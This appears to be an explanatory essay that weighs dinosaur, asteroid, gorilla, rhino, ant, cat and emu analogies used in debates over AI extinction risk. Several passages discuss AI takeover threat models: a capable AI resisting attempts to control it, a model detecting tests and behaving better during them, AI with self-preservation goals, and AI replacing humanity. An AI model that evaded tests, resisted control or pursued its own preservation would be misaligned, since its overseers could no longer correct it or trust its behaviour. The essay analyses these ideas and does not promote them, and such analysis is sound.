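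According to Science Friday's *In Defense Of Dinosaurs*, the popular story used to be that slow, dim-witted dinosaurs had lost out to cleverer mammals, although nobody before 1980 knew what had killed them. The asteroid undermines that story, because no animal of the time was clever enough to stop it.

The palaeontologist Scott Sampson argued the opposite in Scientific American's *Dismiss dinosaurs as failures...and pave a path to a bleak future*, calling dinosaurs a great success because they had lasted 160 million years. Kadidal applies a similar idea to AI in *Reviewing Existential Risk from Superintelligent Machines through Evolutionary Example*, pointing out that life existed long before any animal had neurons. If intelligence matters so little for survival, perhaps a more intelligent AI would not be very dangerous.

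Dinosaurs never had to live alongside anything like humans. Most of the large animals in Australia and the Americas died out after humans arrived. The dinosaurs' long history shows only that animals can do well without high intelligence when no far more capable species wants their land or their meat.

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) compares AI to an asteroid. He argues that if half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction, people would try to deflect it. About half of the AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave AI odds like these, so Tegmark thinks people should respond with similar urgency. However, the survey question was about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as an example, and only about one in six of the researchers contacted replied.

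Astronomers can also calculate an asteroid's path from well-understood laws and correct their estimates quickly, whereas AI researchers have no such laws to work from. In February 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 3 per cent, and within a week new measurements cut it to almost zero.

Another difference is that people are building AI, whereas dinosaurs did not build the asteroid. People can therefore stop AI without inventing anything, but they have reasons not to, because it is useful and profitable. An asteroid also can't evade a spacecraft sent to deflect it, such as the one NASA crashed into Dimorphos, but a capable AI might resist attempts to control it.

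Tegmark's comparison still works as an argument about consistency, because a 10 per cent chance of extinction deserves a serious response whether the cause is an asteroid or AI. But it can't show that 10 per cent is the right figure. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the neuroscientist Blake Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues use asteroids to make the opposite case. They point out that governments spend little on asteroid defence because a large impact is so unlikely, and they think extinction caused by a rogue AI is very unlikely too. Both sides agree that the response should depend on the probability of extinction, but they disagree about how high it is.

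*‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) quotes a 2023 speech in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari compared today's AI to an amoeba that "could become a T. rex within 10 or 20 years". Harari said evolution took hundreds of thousands of years to make that change, but it took more than a billion. The correction strengthens his point that AI changes far faster than species do. But nothing about an amoeba shows that it will become a predator, and most single-celled organisms have only single-celled descendants. The claim that people won't have time to adapt needs support from measurements of AI and of institutions.

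Dinosaurs can also stand for humans about to be replaced. *Excerpt from Ishmael by Daniel Quinn…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes its idea from Quinn's 1992 novel, in which a jellyfish tells the history of the world as if it had been leading up to jellyfish. The post suggests that humans may be making the same mistake. It adds that dinosaurs might still be the most conscious life on Earth if the asteroid had not hit, and that efforts to preserve humanity might prevent something higher, perhaps an AI, from replacing it. The post does not recommend trying to bring about such a replacement.

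Evolution doesn't make each new group of animals better than the last. Even if mammals were an improvement on dinosaurs, AI might not be an improvement on humans, because mammals could probably feel and nobody knows whether an AI can. If it can't, replacing humanity with AI would leave no one to benefit. Humans may not be the most valuable minds possible, but that is an ethical question, which we can't settle by studying extinctions.

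Sceptics also use dinosaurs as a comparison. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, written in late 2025, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour discussing fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*. The audience would first demand to know why anyone expected to clone one. Newport thinks people who discuss how to control superintelligence should have to answer the same kind of question.

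A safety researcher replied in the comments that the talk would make sense if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning *Tyrannosaurus* and some founders of the field were warning of human extinction. The reply seems right. The oldest DNA anyone has recovered is about two million years old, so nobody has the DNA to clone a *Tyrannosaurus*, but no comparable obstacle to superintelligence is known. Newport's best evidence was that coding models struggled to write much beyond simple demonstrations. That evidence is now badly out of date, since Anthropic estimates that AI leads a substantial share of the company's AI research.

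Some of these examples compare AI to the asteroid, and others compare it to the dinosaurs. Sampson compares humanity to the asteroid, because people are now causing a mass extinction. The dinosaurs' extinction fits so many different stories that it can't be strong evidence for any one of them.

### Gorillas, rhinos and ants

Comparisons with living animals do better on the test because a more capable species did cause the harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have little control over their own future. Russell asks whether people could keep control of their own future alongside much more intelligent machines.

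Humans overpowered gorillas with guns, farms and roads, which came from shared knowledge as much as from individual intelligence. AI models learn from much of the same knowledge, so it could make them powerful too. The biggest difference is that the gorillas' ancestors did not design humans, choose what they would want or test them first. AI developers can try to do all three, and Russell wants them to build machines that serve human preferences. The comparison therefore supports the warning that if people give up control to something more capable, their future will depend on its goals.

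That future does not have to be extinction. Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* points out that the fate of the mountain gorilla depends on human goodwill. Only a few hundred existed in the 1980s, but people protected them, and there are now more than 1,000.

Tegmark compares humans facing AI to the West African black rhinoceros, which conservationists declared extinct in 2011. He says people were smarter than these rhinos and had other uses for their land and horns, but didn't hate them. The horn trade fits the comparison poorly, because poachers killed rhinos for a valuable body part and it is hard to see what an AI would want from our bodies. Competition for land is closer to what Tegmark fears.

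Intelligence alone can't explain what happened to rhinos. Hunters had reduced southern white rhinos to fewer than 100 by about 1900, but there are now more than 15,000. People were just as intelligent during the decline as during the recovery. The outcomes differed because of what people wanted and how well they enforced the rules. This supports Tegmark's main point, that the goals of the more powerful party matter, but it also shows that a good outcome is possible. The West African black rhino is a less reassuring example, because it died out even though most people would have preferred to save it.

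Some writers use ants to illustrate how AI might be indifferent to people. In an interview that Newport quotes, Yudkowsky said that people who build a skyscraper on an ant heap are not trying to kill the ants. In *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, the journalist Jonathan Cook (2026) likewise expects that a superintelligence would probably care no more about people than people do about ants or spiders.

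Ants can't negotiate with builders or cut off their electricity, and builders don't need ants to supply their materials. People could negotiate with an AI, cut off its electricity and supply its materials, at least for now. Ants are also doing well as a group. Researchers estimated in 2022 that there were about 20 quadrillion of them, or 2.5 million for every person. The comparison shows that indifference can kill whoever is in the way, but the case for human extinction needs a separate argument that an AI would take over almost the whole planet.

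In 2019 the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever called the way humans treat animals "a good analogy" for how a very powerful AI might treat people, according to ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders*. But people keep some animals as pets, farm others, poison others and spend a lot of money protecting a few, so the analogy doesn't point to any single outcome.

### Cats and emus

Sceptics choose examples of animals that successfully resist more intelligent humans. In his 2016 talk *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Ceglowski imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could study cats for years, but if the cat refused, he could do nothing. Ceglowski chose Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, because an AI would also start without a body. He adds that even Albert Einstein, whom he describes as burly, would have to use force, and that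 the cat might do quite well against him.

These examples show that intelligence doesn't give anyone direct control over another mind. But each involves only one person and a cat on a single afternoon. People as a group decide where hundreds of millions of cats live and whether they can breed. People can't explain anything to a cat or pay it, but an AI can talk to people in their own languages and offer them things they want.

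In Ceglowski's third example, the people have modern weapons. In 1932 an Australian officer and two soldiers with machine guns tried to cull emus that were damaging crops. The birds scattered. After a few weeks the officer claimed fewer than 1,000 kills out of a population of about 20,000, and the soldiers gave up.

The emus' success did not last. The government offered bounties instead, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. People had also wiped out the emus of Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island during the 19th century. Mainland emus survive largely because Australians only wanted fewer of them on farms. The story is good evidence that a more intelligent side can fail at its first attempt, especially if it makes little effort, but not that the weaker side would survive a long and determined campaign.

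### Does the more intelligent species win?

Richards and colleagues reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. Their main example comes from the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, when plants changed the atmosphere as they spread and diversified. This may have helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

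This shows that a species can cause an extinction without intelligence, but intelligence could still help. Sharks can kill people without tools, but people use tools to kill far more sharks.

According to Richards and colleagues, one species causes another's extinction by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsumption, or by altering its environment. They think none of these applies to AI at present, because people supply its energy and chips, it can't physically hunt anyone, and people decide how much carbon dioxide its data centres produce. Their list leaves out disease. A fungus has probably wiped out about 90 species of amphibians since the 1960s, and an AI wouldn't need a body to help someone make a dangerous virus.

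Richards and colleagues' best argument is that AI depends on people. An AI that killed everyone would soon run out of electricity and spare parts, so a superintelligence would have reason to protect humans, as humans have reason to protect the plants that produce their oxygen. They admit this could change if machines ran every mine, ship, power station and chip factory. But they think full automation is a long way off, and that each major step towards it would give people a chance to intervene.

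A critic, replying to Richards and colleagues, accepts that intelligence didn't decide most extinctions, but argues that differences in intelligence between species were usually too small to matter. The gap between humans and other species is much larger, and over the past 100,000 years human intelligence has given people power over almost every other species. The critic also thinks AI's dependence on people is temporary, because countries that give AI more control over their infrastructure may gain economic and military advantages. People might then pass each checkpoint without stopping.

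Even if AI continued to need people, people could still lose control. Farmers depend on chickens, and there are more than 20 billion chickens in the world, but chickens don't control the farms. However, the critic's claim that humanity could not resist assumes an AI that is far more capable than people and has the goal of a world without them. Richards and colleagues dispute that such an AI is likely.

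### How AI differs from any species

AI differs from every animal species in how it came about, because developers choose what a model learns, reward some kinds of behaviour and can run thousands of tests before releasing it. Domestication is therefore a closer comparison than the evolution of wild animals. In 1959 Soviet geneticists began breeding foxes for tameness, and by the tenth generation 18 per cent of the pups were eager for human contact. But unlike a fox, which has no idea what the breeder is looking for, an AI model may detect a test and behave better during it.

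Researchers can also record every calculation inside a model, which they can't do with a living brain, although they understand only part of what they record. They can undo a bad change by returning to an earlier version. But copying has a disadvantage, because a million copies of one model share the same flaws, while wild animals vary enough that a disease or a trap rarely affects them all in the same way.

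AI also did not evolve by competing for food and mates, so there is no reason to assume that it has an animal's hunger or desire to dominate. It might still seek resources if they helped it achieve some other goal. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher quoted in Fortune, warns that building machines much smarter than humans with "their own preservation goals" would be like creating a competitor to humanity. Without such goals, the comparison with a rival species is much weaker.

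The most worrying difference is speed. African animals had hundreds of thousands of years to become wary of human hunters, but companies release new AI models every few months, which is too fast for people to adapt by evolving. Unlike other animals, people can pass laws, build defences or switch machines off, but they have to do so in time.

### Possible is not the same as probable

These comparisons are most useful for showing that an outcome is possible. In the 18th century, scholars still debated whether a species could die out at all. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* recounts how the anatomist Georges Cuvier ended the debate with mammoth fossils. Human history similarly shows that a more capable species can take control of the planet without planning to, and can destroy other species in the process.

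Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter*, similarly calls the emergence of an intelligence that could marginalise humanity "as plausible as human evolution itself". Ceglowski illustrates the same point with the cheetah. Before engines existed, it might have seemed that nothing could move faster on land, but people later built motorcycles, which evolution could never have produced directly. He thinks minds much cleverer than ours may also be possible, though he finds the argument for AI risk unconvincing.

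This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the danger as impossible, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is, since a possible outcome can have a one in a million chance or a 90 per cent chance. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, accept that superintelligent machines are possible and still treat it as an open question how much people should worry about them.

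Someone could try to estimate the probability by counting past cases. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collected such rates for human extinction and for AI capturing humanity's resources. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference class, which is a group of past cases that seem similar enough to the new one to predict it. If AI is like the first people to reach Australia, where most large mammals died out, the outlook is terrible. Africa lost far fewer large mammals. People have wiped out fewer than 2 per cent of the mammal species alive in 1500. None of these classes includes a species that built its own rival and could examine it first.
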